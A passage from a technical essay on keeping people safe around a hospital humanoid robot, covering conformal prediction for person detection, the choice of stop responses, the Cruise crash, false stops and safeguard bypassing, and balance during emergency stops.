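Conformal prediction uses past errors to choose a threshold, and it can output a set of labels instead of a single one. For the corridor robot, the possible labels are "human" and "object". If the set contains both, the recogniser can't rule out a person, so the robot should treat what it has detected as human. It should do the same if the set is empty, which means that neither label fits.

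To decide when "human" belongs in the set, the developers choose an error rate ε and follow these steps:

1. Collect n labelled examples of people that they haven't used for training.
2. For each person, subtract the recogniser's score for "human" from 1. A high result means that the recogniser did badly.
3. Sort the results from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q.
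4. For a new object, include "human" in the set if 1 minus its score is no more than q.

With 999 people and an error rate of 1%, q is the 990th result. If q is 0.97, every object with a score of at least 0.03 gets the label "human". The robot therefore stops for the coat stand, which has a score of 0.05, but not for the patient under the blanket, who has a score of 0.02 and is one of the 1% of people it misses.

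The developers should repeat the procedure for the label "object" using only objects. If they put people and objects into one calibration set, an error rate of 1% would allow 1.4 errors an hour among the 140 things the robot passes. All of those errors could involve people, in which case the robot would make an error on 7% of the people it meets.

The method guarantees that the set for a new person includes "human" with a probability of at least 1 − ε, even if the scores aren't calibrated. The guarantee requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the new person in with the calibration examples would make no statistical difference. It therefore doesn't cover patients at night if the recogniser was calibrated on office staff during the day.

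Taylor and colleagues used a related method, conformal risk control, to choose a threshold that would miss at most 20% of objects. A threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Calibrating separately for night brought the misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee is an average, like an hourly target. It can therefore hold while the recogniser misses one group, such as wheelchair users, far more often than others. Developers can calibrate separately for that group if they have enough examples of it.

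The number of examples needed soon becomes impractical. The position in step 3 can't be higher than n, so n has to be at least 1/ε − 1. For the robot's stricter target of 5 × 10⁻⁸ misses per encounter, n is about 20 million people. At 20 encounters an hour, the robot would need about 114 years of continuous work to meet them all. The easier target of 5 × 10⁻⁶ needs about 200,000 people, or nearly 14 months. Taking more images of each person doesn't reduce the number of people needed.

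With the minimum number of examples, q is the worst result in the set. The robot would have to stop for any object that looks at least as human as the least recognisable of 20 million people, which could include most furniture.

### A framework with a failure rate

In April 2026 Thumm and colleagues published a framework that applies conformal prediction to people's movements around a robot arm. It produces an estimate of dangerous failures per hour, and it works in five steps:

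1. Two cameras film the person, and software finds 13 joints, such as elbows and knees, in each image. It also estimates how uncertain each position is.
2. The software combines the two views into a three-dimensional pose.
3. A second model uses the last 50 poses, covering two seconds, to predict the next 10, covering 0.4 seconds.
4. Conformal prediction turns each predicted joint position into a sphere that should contain the joint with a probability of 99.99%.
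5. A safety program called SARA shield plans each small movement of the arm together with a way to stop afterwards. It allows the movement only if the arm can't touch any of the places where the person might be before it has stopped.

Two monitors check for unfamiliar images and unfamiliar movements. If an image is unfamiliar, the framework substitutes the pose it had predicted for that moment. Without this, a single flagged image would make the next 50 poses unusable. The substitution reduced the share of time without enough valid poses from 16.6% to 12.6%, while the average error in joint positions rose by about 1 millimetre. The conformal guarantee doesn't cover predictions made from substituted poses.

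Thumm and colleagues tested the framework on Human3.6M, recordings of people moving in a laboratory. They compared it with the standard assumption that a person can move at 2 metres a second in any direction.

| How the framework predicts where the person could be | Median volume of the predicted region | Upper bound on dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Standard worst-case movement | 0.686 m³ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
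| Conformal, calibrated for each joint and moment | 0.090 m³ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, one threshold for the whole movement | 0.413 m³ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| No conformal calibration | 0.011 m³ | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

The main version is calibrated for each joint. Its spheres are 7.6 times smaller than under the standard assumption, so the arm can keep working closer to people. The version with one threshold saves less space, but its failure rate is about 50 times lower, so it would be the better starting point for a hospital. Without conformal calibration, the failure rate is far too high, which is good evidence that the models' own estimates of uncertainty can't be trusted.

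The figure of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ is just inside the range for PL d, even though at least one joint left its sphere in 1.3% of the predictions. Thumm and colleagues then simulated 265 billion placements of these failed predictions around the arm, and only four led to a contact that the safety program hadn't prevented. With a check every 4 milliseconds, these two rates give about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour. The published figure is higher because it is an upper bound with 99.999% confidence.

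Most of the safety therefore comes from people being out of the arm's path when a prediction fails. In the simulation, a person was in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes an hour. The result would be worse for a robot that spends more time close to people.

The test data are also narrow. One person supplied all the test movements, and the calibration data came from half of another person's recordings, so the results can't show much about how the error varies between people. Thumm and colleagues also removed movements faster than 2 metres a second, which would include some of the sudden movements a safeguard most needs to handle. Joints fell outside their spheres 1.6 times in 10,000, although the calibration aimed for at most one.

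They don't claim that their framework is certified. They call the failure rate "necessary but not sufficient" for PL d, because ISO 13849-1 also requires a suitable control architecture and protection against software faults and common causes. The framework has only one channel, so a single fault could disable it. In tests with a real arm and one depth camera, the arm always stopped before the operator could reach it, but they don't say how many tests they ran.

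The framework also assumes that exactly one person is present, and it treats an image without a person as unfamiliar. It predicts where a known person will move, whereas the corridor robot must first detect whether anyone is there. The calculations took 66 milliseconds on a powerful desktop computer, including 45 milliseconds for the two monitors. In 66 milliseconds, the corridor robot and a walking person get 14 centimetres closer to each other.

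### Errors that no monitor reports

Thumm and colleagues' monitors removed only 2 of the 436 failed predictions in their test. If the monitors flagged about 10% of the test data, as they did with ordinary inputs, flagging the same share at random would have removed about 44. In the other 434 failures, the movements looked familiar but the spheres were too small.

Every method could miss the patient under the grey blanket. Suppose the recogniser draws no box around her. Temperature scaling then has no score to correct, and several models trained on similar pictures all miss her. The image is sharp and familiar, her hands and feet are covered, and the tracker has no earlier detection to use. Under conformal prediction, she would be one of the permitted errors.

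Such people may not be rare. In Taylor and colleagues' tests on street images, the detector left 11% to 18% of objects without a box, even though it kept every box scoring 0.001 or more. Lowering the stopping threshold doesn't help these people, because they have no score to compare with it. A robot relying on the recogniser alone would have to stop for an empty corridor too in order to stop for the patient.

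## Choosing between stopping and carrying on

A robot that stops in an open corridor because it mistakes a coat stand for a person wastes a few seconds and hurts nobody. But a robot that freezes while pressing a patient against a wall keeps pressing, and one that freezes while helping her out of a chair leaves her hanging on its arm. Designers therefore need responses other than stopping, and a way to choose between them when recognition is uncertain.

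### Six responses

| Response | What the robot needs to know about people |
|---|---|
| Slow down | Only that somebody may be near |
| Hold still | That nobody is trapped by it or needs it to keep moving |
| Step away | Where everyone nearby is, including behind it |
| Sit or kneel | That no part of anyone is in the space its body will move into |
| Go limp | That nobody is within reach of its fall or relying on its support |
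| Finish the movement, then stop | Where people will be until the movement ends |

Slowing down requires the least information but is also the least effective option. If the corridor robot slows from its assumed 0.5 metres a second to 0.2, its kinetic energy falls from 7.5 joules to 1.2, but the separation distance only shrinks from 2.27 metres to 2.06 because the person is still walking.

A robot that holds still can't walk into someone, even if the recogniser has put that person in the wrong place.

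Stepping away depends heavily on knowing where people are. The corridor robot takes two seconds to retreat one metre, and a person walks 3.2 metres in that time, so it can't outrun anyone. It may also back into someone. Suppose it retreats 26 times an hour, at 20 encounters and 6 false stops, somebody is close behind it one time in 20, and it misses one such person in 100. It would back into someone about once every 77 hours, and in most of those cases standing still would have hurt nobody.

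Sitting or kneeling lowers the robot, so it has a shorter distance to fall. On the way down, though, its hips and knees move through space that may contain a child or somebody's feet. Once down, it can't quickly get out of the way, and it becomes a low obstacle in the corridor.

If a robot 1.7 metres tall loses power and its whole body goes limp, it could fall on anyone within about 1.7 metres. If only one arm goes limp, the robot stays standing and the arm stops pushing, which helps a person it was pressing against but harms someone who was leaning on it.

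Finishing a movement makes sense when stopping partway would be worse, as when the robot is lowering a heavy tray onto a table. If lowering it takes two more seconds, the robot has to rule out anyone reaching the space under the tray in that time, including someone who is now 3 metres away.

### An unsure recogniser leaves the safe state unclear

Engineers normally choose a machine's safe state in advance. For a metal press, that state is stationary, even if a sensor fails. But a humanoid's safest response depends on where the person is.

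| Where the person is | Hold still | Step back | Sit | Go limp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two metres ahead | Safe | Safe if nobody is behind | Safe | Probably out of reach |
| Close behind | Safe | Hits them | May land on them | May fall on them |
| On the floor at its feet | Safe | Safe if nobody is behind | May land on them | Falls on them |
| Leaning on its arm | Safe for a short time | They may fall | They may fall | They may fall |
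| Between the robot and a wall | They stay trapped | Frees them | May crush them | May free them or fall against them |

None of the four responses is safe in every row. The robot uses information from the recogniser to choose a row, so when the recogniser fails, the robot loses both the signal to respond and the means of choosing a response. An engineer can't fix this by writing "go to the safe state on any failure" into the specification, because the robot can't determine which state is safe.

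Holding still is the best choice when the robot can't tell where a person is. It is a poor choice only when the robot is trapping someone or when someone can't stay as they are for long. In both cases the robot is already touching the person, so force sensors in its joints can provide evidence that the cameras can't. A sensible default is to hold still unless there is positive evidence that doing something else would be safer.

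The default is to stop because a moving robot can create a new hazard in any direction it moves, while a stationary robot mostly leaves existing hazards as they are. Some designers would object that this favours inaction, and there would be no reason to prefer stopping if both responses were equally likely to hurt someone. The preference is weaker for hazards that get worse with time, such as a fire.

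### What Agility says about Digit 5

Agility Robotics plans to sell a humanoid, Digit 5, that chooses between several of these responses. The company presented it in *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (15 September 2026). According to the announcement, as quoted in Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026), Digit 5 monitors for people continuously and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". In Agility's promotional video, the robot drops to its knees when somebody comes round a corner.

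Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, told Ars Technica that the robot's response depends on "exactly what sort of human presence is detected". This is a big change from the third-generation Digit, whose only functional safety measure, according to Agility Robotics, was a remote emergency stop. The recogniser now has to identify the kind of presence as well as detect a person. If the robot sits for one kind and steps aside for another, confusing the two can lead to the wrong movement even when the person has been detected.

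techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* adds that a separate safety controller triggers the responses when someone gets too close. A separate controller is good protection against a crash in the main software, but it still needs a correct report that someone is there. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the robot also gives visual and sound signals when it is about to move. These could help people whom the recogniser misses, as long as they notice the signals and can get out of the way.

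Coverage of the launch leaves out most of what a buyer would need to judge the safeguard:

- how many people the robot misses, and how often it stops for nobody
- how far away a person has to be for each response
- how it chooses between stopping and sitting
- how long it takes to sit, and whether its legs then lose power
- what it does when the recogniser is unsure
- what performance level the complete chain reaches

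How quickly a robot can lower itself matters most at a corner like the one in the video. At the corridor robot's blind corner, a walking person reaches the robot about 0.75 seconds after coming into view. If the robot takes longer than that to kneel, it will still be moving down when they meet.

McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, an interview with Agility, describes a different response, in which the robot must first recognise that it has met a human and "not a stone pillar", then power off parts of itself. The two accounts would be consistent if Digit 5 sat down before cutting the power, but neither confirms this. Agility also claims in the interview to have solved the problem of working safely near people, but it gives no test results and hasn't yet delivered the product.

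Claims Journal reports that Agility's robots have worked more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites. But the earlier Digits had to work behind barriers, so those hours provide evidence about lifting and walking but include few encounters with people. Claims Journal also notes that humanoids with legs are less predictable than similar robots on wheels and pose a greater risk near people. Digit 5 weighs 129 kg, more than twice as much as the corridor robot.

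techAU gives the first half of 2027 for early access and the end of 2027 for general sale, and notes that Digit 5 still has to be certified. Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, said in ITPro's *Can robots work safely alongside humans?* that no humanoid then had certification to work outside a protected area. Agility is also adding protection from outside the robot. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, describes a partnership with Fort Robotics that includes a pendant with which a manager can stop a robot at once, and systems that extend its safety sensing beyond its own sensors. The pendant works only if the manager is watching the right robot at the right moment, which becomes less likely as the fleet grows.

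### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, hit a pedestrian and stopped. It then moved off again, with her underneath, to reach what its software treated as a safer place. The main account is a January 2024 report that Cruise and General Motors commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

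A car with a human driver hit the woman first, at a junction on Market Street, and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but struck and ran over her. It stopped, then tried to pull over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) and reaching 7.7 mph (3.4 metres a second) before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

Exponent found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. After a minor side impact, pulling over would clear the traffic lane. A camera on the left side of the car captured the woman's feet and lower legs, and the software briefly detected her legs, but it did not classify or track her as a person. In Exponent's view, an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had happened and would have investigated before driving on.

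Pulling over was the car's version of a minimum risk condition, and there were good reasons for it. A car standing in a traffic lane at night may cause another crash, and San Francisco's fire department had complained that stationary robotaxis were getting in the way of its crews. But the system wrongly treated the absence of a tracked person as evidence that the road around the car was clear, even though the woman had been in front of the car moments earlier and nothing had shown her leaving.

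Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after a crash like this one. In its recall notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator, Cruise estimated that without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The estimate is the company's own and covers a wide range, but it suggests that ordinary road testing would have been very unlikely to reveal the problem.

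A corridor robot could make the same mistake at walking pace. Suppose it bumps into a patient with a walking frame, she falls, and the tray hides her. Its planner may then try to clear the corridor by moving the robot to an alcove. A tracker that keeps a record of hidden people would prevent this if the recogniser had detected her before the fall. The robot should also treat any unexplained impact as contact with a person, and stay put until someone has checked.

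### Fail-safe or fail-operational in a care robot

Social and care robots keep people company, fetch things for them or help them move. A designer has to decide whether such a robot should stop when something fails (fail-safe) or keep its safety functions running (fail-operational).

The case for fail-safe behaviour is that a robot with unreliable sensors should do as little as possible. Stopping takes less information than any response that requires movement. It is also easier to test, because there is only one outcome to check. Staff can predict what a stationary robot will do, and in a hospital somebody can usually reach it within minutes. The Cruise car would have done less harm if it had followed this rule.

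Fail-operational design assumes that a person may be depending on the robot when it fails. If the robot is holding them up, withdrawing that support puts them in danger. In a private home at night, it may be hours before anyone comes. A companion robot that shuts down completely when its camera fails also stops listening for calls for help, even though its microphone still works.

To carry on after a failure, however, a robot needs separate power, sensors and computing for every function that has to keep working, and its developers have to show that those functions still work when something else fails. The robot may also be relying on the recogniser that has just failed.

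The five situations below suggest that a care robot needs both kinds of behaviour at once.

If a robot carrying hot soup stops suddenly, it can throw the soup over someone. When a bowl slows down, the surface of the liquid tilts at an angle whose tangent is the deceleration divided by gravity. The corridor robot normally slows by 0.5 metres a second squared, which tilts the soup by about 3 degrees and raises it by 5 millimetres at the edge of a bowl 20 centimetres wide. If a version on wheels stopped in a tenth of a second, the soup would tilt by 27 degrees and rise by 5 centimetres, even without sloshing. Stopping that fast would reduce the separation distance to 0.6 metres. However, student slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2021) summarise the emergency-stop standard ISO 13850, which requires that a stop not create additional hazards, and the same should apply to a protective stop.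 A robot with soup should give up the delivery but keep the tray level and brake gently, which means it must detect people from farther away.

**Supporting a patient who is standing up.** Suppose the robot is carrying 30 kg of a patient's weight when its camera fails. If its arm goes limp, she drops. If the arm locks, she has something firm to hold, but she may be in a half-crouch that she can't keep up for long. The robot has to go on supporting her and lower her slowly back onto the chair. Its best source for the chair's position is probably its record of where she was sitting a few seconds earlier. Of the five cases, this is the clearest one for fail-operational behaviour.

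If a robot holding a child's hand stops walking and keeps its grip, it may hold the child in the path of a bed that a porter is pushing. If it opens its hand, the child may run towards a staircase. The robot should probably stop walking and loosen its grip enough for the child to pull free, while calling an adult. Near stairs or traffic, keeping a light hold may be safer. Designers can avoid most of this difficulty by letting a robot take a child's hand only when an adult is beside them.

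**Blocking a fire exit.** A robot that stops in a fire exit may endanger people it never touches. An evacuation also prolongs a presence-based stop indefinitely, because each person who passes keeps the robot from moving. The robot should plan its route so that it never waits in a doorway. If it does stop in one, it should creep aside when it can confirm that the space beside it is empty. Staff should also be able to push it aside without a password or a tool, because a 60 kg robot with locked joints obstructs people trying to get out.

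A robot that is pressing someone against a wall has to release them, even if the recogniser detects nobody, because holding still would keep the force on them. It can do this without knowing exactly where the person is. Its joint sensors have recorded the movement that led to the contact, so it can stop pushing and reverse the last few centimetres. This is much safer than planning a new route away from the wall, which could drag the person along or take the robot into somebody else.

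In four of the five cases, the robot should give up its task, as a fail-safe machine would, but maintain one function that someone's safety depends on: a level tray, a supporting arm, a loose grip or the ability to release pressure. At the fire exit, that function is getting out of the way. Designers therefore need to list what people may depend on at each stage of the work. The labels "fail-safe" and "fail-operational" suit individual functions better than a whole robot.

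### When touching people is the job

A stop triggered by human presence is useless for a robot that helps someone to stand. The person is present for the whole task, so the recogniser would either stop the robot before it began or have to be muted throughout.

In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, Melonee Wise, a roboticist then at Agility, distinguishes cooperative safety, which lets a person and a robot share a space without touching the same things, from collaborative safety, which lets them touch the same piece at the same time. She said that no humanoid was even cooperatively safe at that point. Supporting a patient goes further than either, because the robot is handling a person.

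The recogniser's question then changes from "is a human there?" to "is this the contact we intended?" To answer it, the robot needs to know:

- which part of the body it is touching
- how hard it is pushing, and in which direction
- whether the force is changing as the task predicts
- whether the person can pull away

Suppose the patient's weight on the robot's arm rises from 30 kg to 50 kg in half a second. If she is leaning on it to get her balance, the robot should hold firm, but if she has fainted, it should lower her. The force reading is the same in both cases, so the robot needs more evidence, such as whether her knees have bent or whether she answers a question. If it is still unsure, lowering her slowly is the better choice, since someone who was only leaning can object.

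When a robot is holding a patient, the equivalent of a missed detection is accepting harmful contact as intended, and the equivalent of a false stop is letting go because a normal movement looked wrong. A false stop in the corridor causes a ten-second delay, but letting go of a patient could cause a fall. A designer can't simply shift the threshold towards caution, because both errors can injure the patient.

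The robot also has to distinguish the patient from everyone else. If the hospital mutes presence detection during a transfer, a nurse who reaches in to help loses its protection too. The robot should be allowed to touch only one person, and preferably only one part of that person's body, while the usual rules still apply to anyone else who comes close.

### The price of false stops

The corridor robot's false stops cost it only about a minute an hour. The greater cost may come from how people react.

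Operators bypass protection that gets in their way. In a 2006 survey, the German insurers' federation HVBG, a predecessor of DGUV, estimated that people bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or some of the time. These were fixed machines, and the figure is 20 years old, but a porter with a late delivery would have the same motive. Developers also bypass protection, as Uber did with its one-second wait before emergency braking.

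Switching the protection off even occasionally can cancel out the safety gained from years of work on the recogniser. Suppose the robot exactly meets the easier of its two targets, one missed detection in 200,000 encounters. At 20 encounters an hour, it averages 0.0001 missed detections an hour. If a porter switches the protection off for one hour in every 100, the robot also averages 0.2 unprotected encounters an hour, 2,000 times the number of missed detections. A somewhat less sensitive recogniser that nobody switches off could therefore protect more people.

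A robot that beeps whenever it starts moving would add to the many alarms that hospital staff already hear. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, reported in its 2013 alert *Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* that 85% to 99% of alarms need no clinical action. It explained that staff who hear hundreds of alarms a day become desensitised, turn the volume down or switch them off. Hospitals had reported 98 alarm-related incidents to the Commission over three and a half years, 80 of which ended in a death.

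*Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports a laboratory experiment in which students worked on one task while alarms interrupted them. The alarms were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students responded roughly in proportion to how often the alarms were genuine, so those with the least reliable alarms ignored most of them. If people in the corridor behaved like this, they would heed about three-quarters of the robot's warnings, because 6 of its 26 stops an hour are false. But most people would probably take more notice of a 60 kg machine walking towards them than of an alarm during a computer task.

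There is also evidence that people forgive robots too easily. *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports that all 26 participants followed a robot guide in a building filled with artificial smoke, although half had just watched it do a poor job of finding its way to a room. So it isn't safe to assume that visible mistakes will make bystanders keep their distance.

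Correct stops can change people's behaviour too. People who have seen the robot stop 50 times may no longer step aside for it, and children may make a game of stopping it. *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues, 2015) describes children in a Japanese shopping mall who persistently blocked a robot's way and sometimes hit it. The researchers made the robot move towards adults when it was likely to be mistreated. In this case, moving away from the children was better than standing still.

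This weakens an assumption behind the easier target, that only one missed detection in 100 injures someone because most people get out of the way. If people come to rely on the robot to stop, and one miss in 10 causes an injury, the target tightens from one miss in 200,000 encounters to one in 2 million. None of the studies measured this for humanoids in hospitals. The hospital would have to watch how people behave around the robot after a few months, since their first-day behaviour is a poor guide.

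Some measures make false stops less disruptive without reducing the protection. The robot can show what it has stopped for, for example by pointing a light at it, so that a porter can move an object such as a coat stand. It can also have a button that allows one slow pass while the porter holds it down and watches, which gives an impatient porter an alternative to switching off the safeguard for the rest of the shift. The hospital can count bypasses, because a rising number is an early sign that there are too many false stops.

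### Responses for the corridor robot

The table shows what the corridor robot might do at three levels of doubt. "Little doubt" means the recogniser reports a person at a known position, or the sensors confirm empty space. "Some doubt" means something at a known position may be a person, with a probability above the stopping threshold. "Serious doubt" means the robot can't determine whether anyone is there or where they are, for example because a camera has failed or the tracker has lost somebody. The speeds, distances and times are assumed.

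| Situation | Little doubt | Some doubt | Serious doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking along the corridor | Stop for a person at 2.27 m plus allowances; otherwise carry on | Stop as for a person; after 10 seconds look again from another angle, then pass at 0.1 m/s with a metre to spare, or call staff | Stop smoothly, hold still and call staff |
| Handing over a tray | Approach slowly; afterwards stay put until the person has moved away | Hold still and let the person come to the tray | Hold still, keep the tray level and call staff |
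| Carrying hot soup | Brake gently, starting farther away | The same, and don't pass until staff have checked | Brake gently, hold still and keep the tray level |
| Standing in a fire exit | Move aside through space confirmed as empty | Move aside at 0.1 m/s, away from the doubtful object | Hold still, sound an alert and let staff push it clear |
| Unexpected contact | Stop pushing, reverse the last few centimetres, then hold still | The same | The same |

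In a slow pass at 0.1 metres a second, the robot has 0.3 joules of kinetic energy, so the impact alone is unlikely to hurt someone, though it could unbalance a frail patient. The robot responds to unexpected contact in the same way at every level of doubt because this response relies on its own joint sensors. If the robot is in a fire exit under serious doubt, it depends on a member of staff being there to push it, so the hospital should keep the robot's routes away from exits.

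No monitor flags the patient under the grey blanket, and even a depth sensor may register her wheelchair as furniture, so she would probably fall under "little doubt". The robot would carry on at 0.5 metres a second. Only the last row of the table would protect her, and it would apply only after the robot had touched her.

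## Stopping a robot that must balance

Holding still is the best default for a robot that has lost track of people, but a two-legged robot must keep its motors running to stay upright. The motors correct its balance many times a second, even when it seems motionless. If the motors, the battery or the balancing software fails, the robot falls and may land on someone.

### What happens when the power goes off

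According to the *Emergency Halt Procedure* in the documentation for Kangaroo, a two-legged robot, pressing the emergency stop cuts power to every motor. The robot's legs go limp and it collapses. Operators must keep clear, and they must secure the robot to a crane or other support before pressing the button, which is hard to do in an emergency.

Locking the joints of a balancing robot does not stop it safely. *AI-SafeHumanRobot*, a project description from the German university RPTU, explains that sudden braking turns a humanoid into an inverted pendulum, which then falls uncontrollably.

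A stiff rod 1.7 metres tall, with 60 kg spread evenly along it, roughly approximates the corridor robot in such a fall. Starting from a lean of 5 degrees, it hits the floor after about 1.2 seconds, and its head lands at 7 metres a second. Its centre of mass drops 0.85 metres, which releases 60 × 9.81 × 0.85 = 500 joules, 67 times the energy the robot has when walking. A limp robot folds up as it falls and lands differently, but it releases about as much energy. A healthy adult who reacted at once might just manage to walk clear in 1.2 seconds, but a patient with a walking frame would not.

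The corridor robot is slightly lighter than the average humanoid, which *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) gives as 163 centimetres tall and 66 kg. The study warns that a humanoid that fails could trap a toddler or an elderly person beneath it.

Falling onto a person was also the most frequent type of accident among the 126 events in *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026), with 18 cases. Another six involved a stop or restart that went wrong. The events came from research papers, demonstration reports and online videos, so they show what can happen around humanoids but not how often it happens.

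### Stopping on two feet and in mid-step

A moving robot can come to rest without another step only if its feet already reach far enough ahead. In the simplest model of walking, the point they have to reach, called the capture point, lies this far in front of the centre of mass:

x = v × √(h / g)

Here v is the robot's speed, h is the height of its centre of mass and g is gravity. For the corridor robot, x is 0.5 × √(0.85 / 9.81), or about 15 centimetres.

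Suppose the stop command arrives when both feet are on the floor and the front toe is 30 centimetres ahead of the centre of mass. The capture point is within reach, so the robot can brake by pushing against its front foot.

Suppose the stop command arrives mid-step, when the robot is standing on one foot whose toe is only 12 centimetres ahead. If the robot froze, it would topple over that toe. Before it can stop, it has to swing the other foot forward and put it down beyond the capture point, which keeps moving ahead while the foot is in the air.

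Ding and colleagues conclude that a humanoid's stopping time depends on where it is in its step, and that designers have to plan for the slowest case. A corridor robot that always stopped in 0.3 seconds would need a separation distance of about 1 metre instead of 2.27 metres, but a patient can appear at a point in the step when stopping takes longer.

### Why a harder stop can be more dangerous

When the robot brakes, its feet slow down before its upper body does. To keep it from tipping, the floor has to push up on its feet at a point h × a / g ahead of the centre of mass, where h is the height of the centre of mass, a is the deceleration and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At the corridor robot's normal deceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared, that distance is 4 centimetres. If the robot tried to stop in a tenth of a second, the distance would be 43 centimetres, well beyond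 its front toe, and it would pitch forward. Leaning back or swinging its arms could make up only part of the difference.

*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* reports a similar effect in a simulated G1. When Sun and colleagues raised the floor's friction, the share of moments from which the robot couldn't stop safely rose from 30.5% to 36.8%. They explain that the robot's feet could no longer slip slightly, so braking hard tipped it over the edges of its feet. Slip-resistant floors meant to protect patients may therefore make a robot more likely to fall when it brakes hard.

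False stops are also more dangerous on two legs, because any stop can end in a fall. If missing a person is 10,000 times as bad as a false stop, as assumed earlier, the robot should stop for anything with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being human. Suppose, though, that one stop in 1,000 ends in a fall, and that a fall is as bad as missing a person. The risk of falling then adds the expected harm of ten false stops to every stop, which raises the threshold to about 1 in 900. The robot would have to walk past some doubtful objects that it should stop for if its balance were more reliable.

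### The Siemens study

Ding and colleagues built their cell at Siemens to find out which part of a humanoid's protective stop existing standards can't cover. They used certified components and established methods from the light curtain to the safety controller, so they could attribute anything they couldn't assess to the robot itself.

The stop command travels by radio under a safety protocol called PROFIsafe, which numbers the messages and checks them for errors. If no valid message arrives within a set time, the robot has to come to a standstill. An ordinary Linux computer on the robot receives the command and passes it to the walking controller. The robot also has a laser scanner that stops it for obstacles, but Ding and colleagues leave the scanner out of their safety argument because they haven't established how reliable it is.

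| Step | Time | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The light curtain responds | 11 ms | Data sheet |
| The input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms | Settings |
| The safety controller runs its program | 15–40 ms | Measurement |
| The radio message arrives | 30–39 ms, with a limit of 192 ms | Settings and measurement |
| The robot processes the message | 5–20 ms | Measurement |
| The robot comes to a balanced stand | 300–1,000 ms | Measurement |

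Ding and colleagues give a worst-case total of about 1.1 seconds, which matches the sum of the slowest steps only if the radio message takes 39 milliseconds. The protocol allows up to 192 milliseconds, which would raise the total to 1.27 seconds and let a walking person come another 24 centimetres closer. A designer should use the 1.27-second total.

They also tested connection failures by switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting an antenna, disconnecting the wired link and stopping the safety controller, three times each. In all 12 trials, the G1 came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

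This is good evidence that the robot doesn't keep walking when it loses contact, but much weaker evidence of how often a stop ends in a fall. Twelve successes in a row are statistically compatible with a fall in as many as one stop in five. The corridor robot makes 26 stops an hour, counting false ones, so a limit of 10⁻⁶ dangerous falls an hour would allow only one dangerous fall in every 26 million stops. The balancing software was also working in every trial, so the trials don't show what happens when it fails.

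Ding and colleagues have not yet reported how the stopping distance changes with speed, or how often the system stops the robot needlessly. They also note that stopping the robot while it is handling an object may leave the object in an uncertain position. This matters little for a small cube, but it could matter more if a hospital robot were holding hot soup.

### The fail-passive gap

Machinery standards assume that a stopped machine is safe once its power is off, which isn't true of a standing humanoid. Ding and colleagues call this mismatch the fail-passive gap. In their cell, the gap begins where the stop command reaches the robot, because from there the onboard computer and balancing software do the job of contactors, and neither has an established failure rate.

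Ding and colleagues therefore don't claim a performance level for the complete system. They also don't claim that the onboard computer is fit for safety functions, or that the failure rates they took from a Siemens reference design apply to their own cell. This caution is justified because a certified chain that ends in uncertified balancing software could easily look safer than it is.

A better computer on the robot would solve only part of the problem. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that one version of Digit has a safety controller that meets PL d. Such a controller can reliably trigger a stop, but the robot must still stop without falling. If the power goes off at the end of Digit's category 1 stop while the robot is still standing, something else must support it.

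The hazard also continues after a successful stop. If the corridor robot waits for staff, its battery may run down or a passing bed may bump it. Until someone can quantify these risks, Ding and colleagues recommend limiting how fast the robot walks and how often it has to stop, and providing physical protection against falls.

### Predicting whether the robot can stop

A humanoid can't stop safely from every position, so Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to monitor whether it still can. The network estimates the probability that, if a stop began now, the robot would reach a stable standing posture without falling, hitting anything it shouldn't or exceeding its joint limits. If the probability is too low, the monitor is meant to trigger the stop before a safe stop becomes impossible.

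They trained it in four steps:

1. A G1 picked up an object from a conveyor, carried it to another place and put it down, while they recorded its movements.
2. They loaded moments from these recordings into a simulator and started a stop from each one.
3. They labelled each moment safe or unsafe according to how the simulated stop ended.
4. They trained the network on these labels, then added more moments from the parts of the task where it made the most mistakes.

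The fourth step greatly reduced the training data needed. In simulation, the monitor correctly identified 87.9% of unsafe moments after training on 7,339 examples. Sampling the same number of runs evenly used 12,564 examples, and the monitor identified a similar share, 89.2%.

The monitor was tested on five runs of the real G1 that were not used in its training. It correctly identified 94.1% of the moments when stopping would have been unsafe, but it also raised a false alarm in 30.0% of the moments when the robot could have stopped safely. The robot's movements in these runs were real, but the outcomes of the stops appear to have come from the simulator.

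Most of the unsafe moments also had little to do with balance. Sun and colleagues explain that these moments typically occurred when the robot's legs were still and its upper body hit something during the stop. The monitor is therefore better evidence that a network can predict collisions with a conveyor than that it can predict falls.

### Choosing to fall

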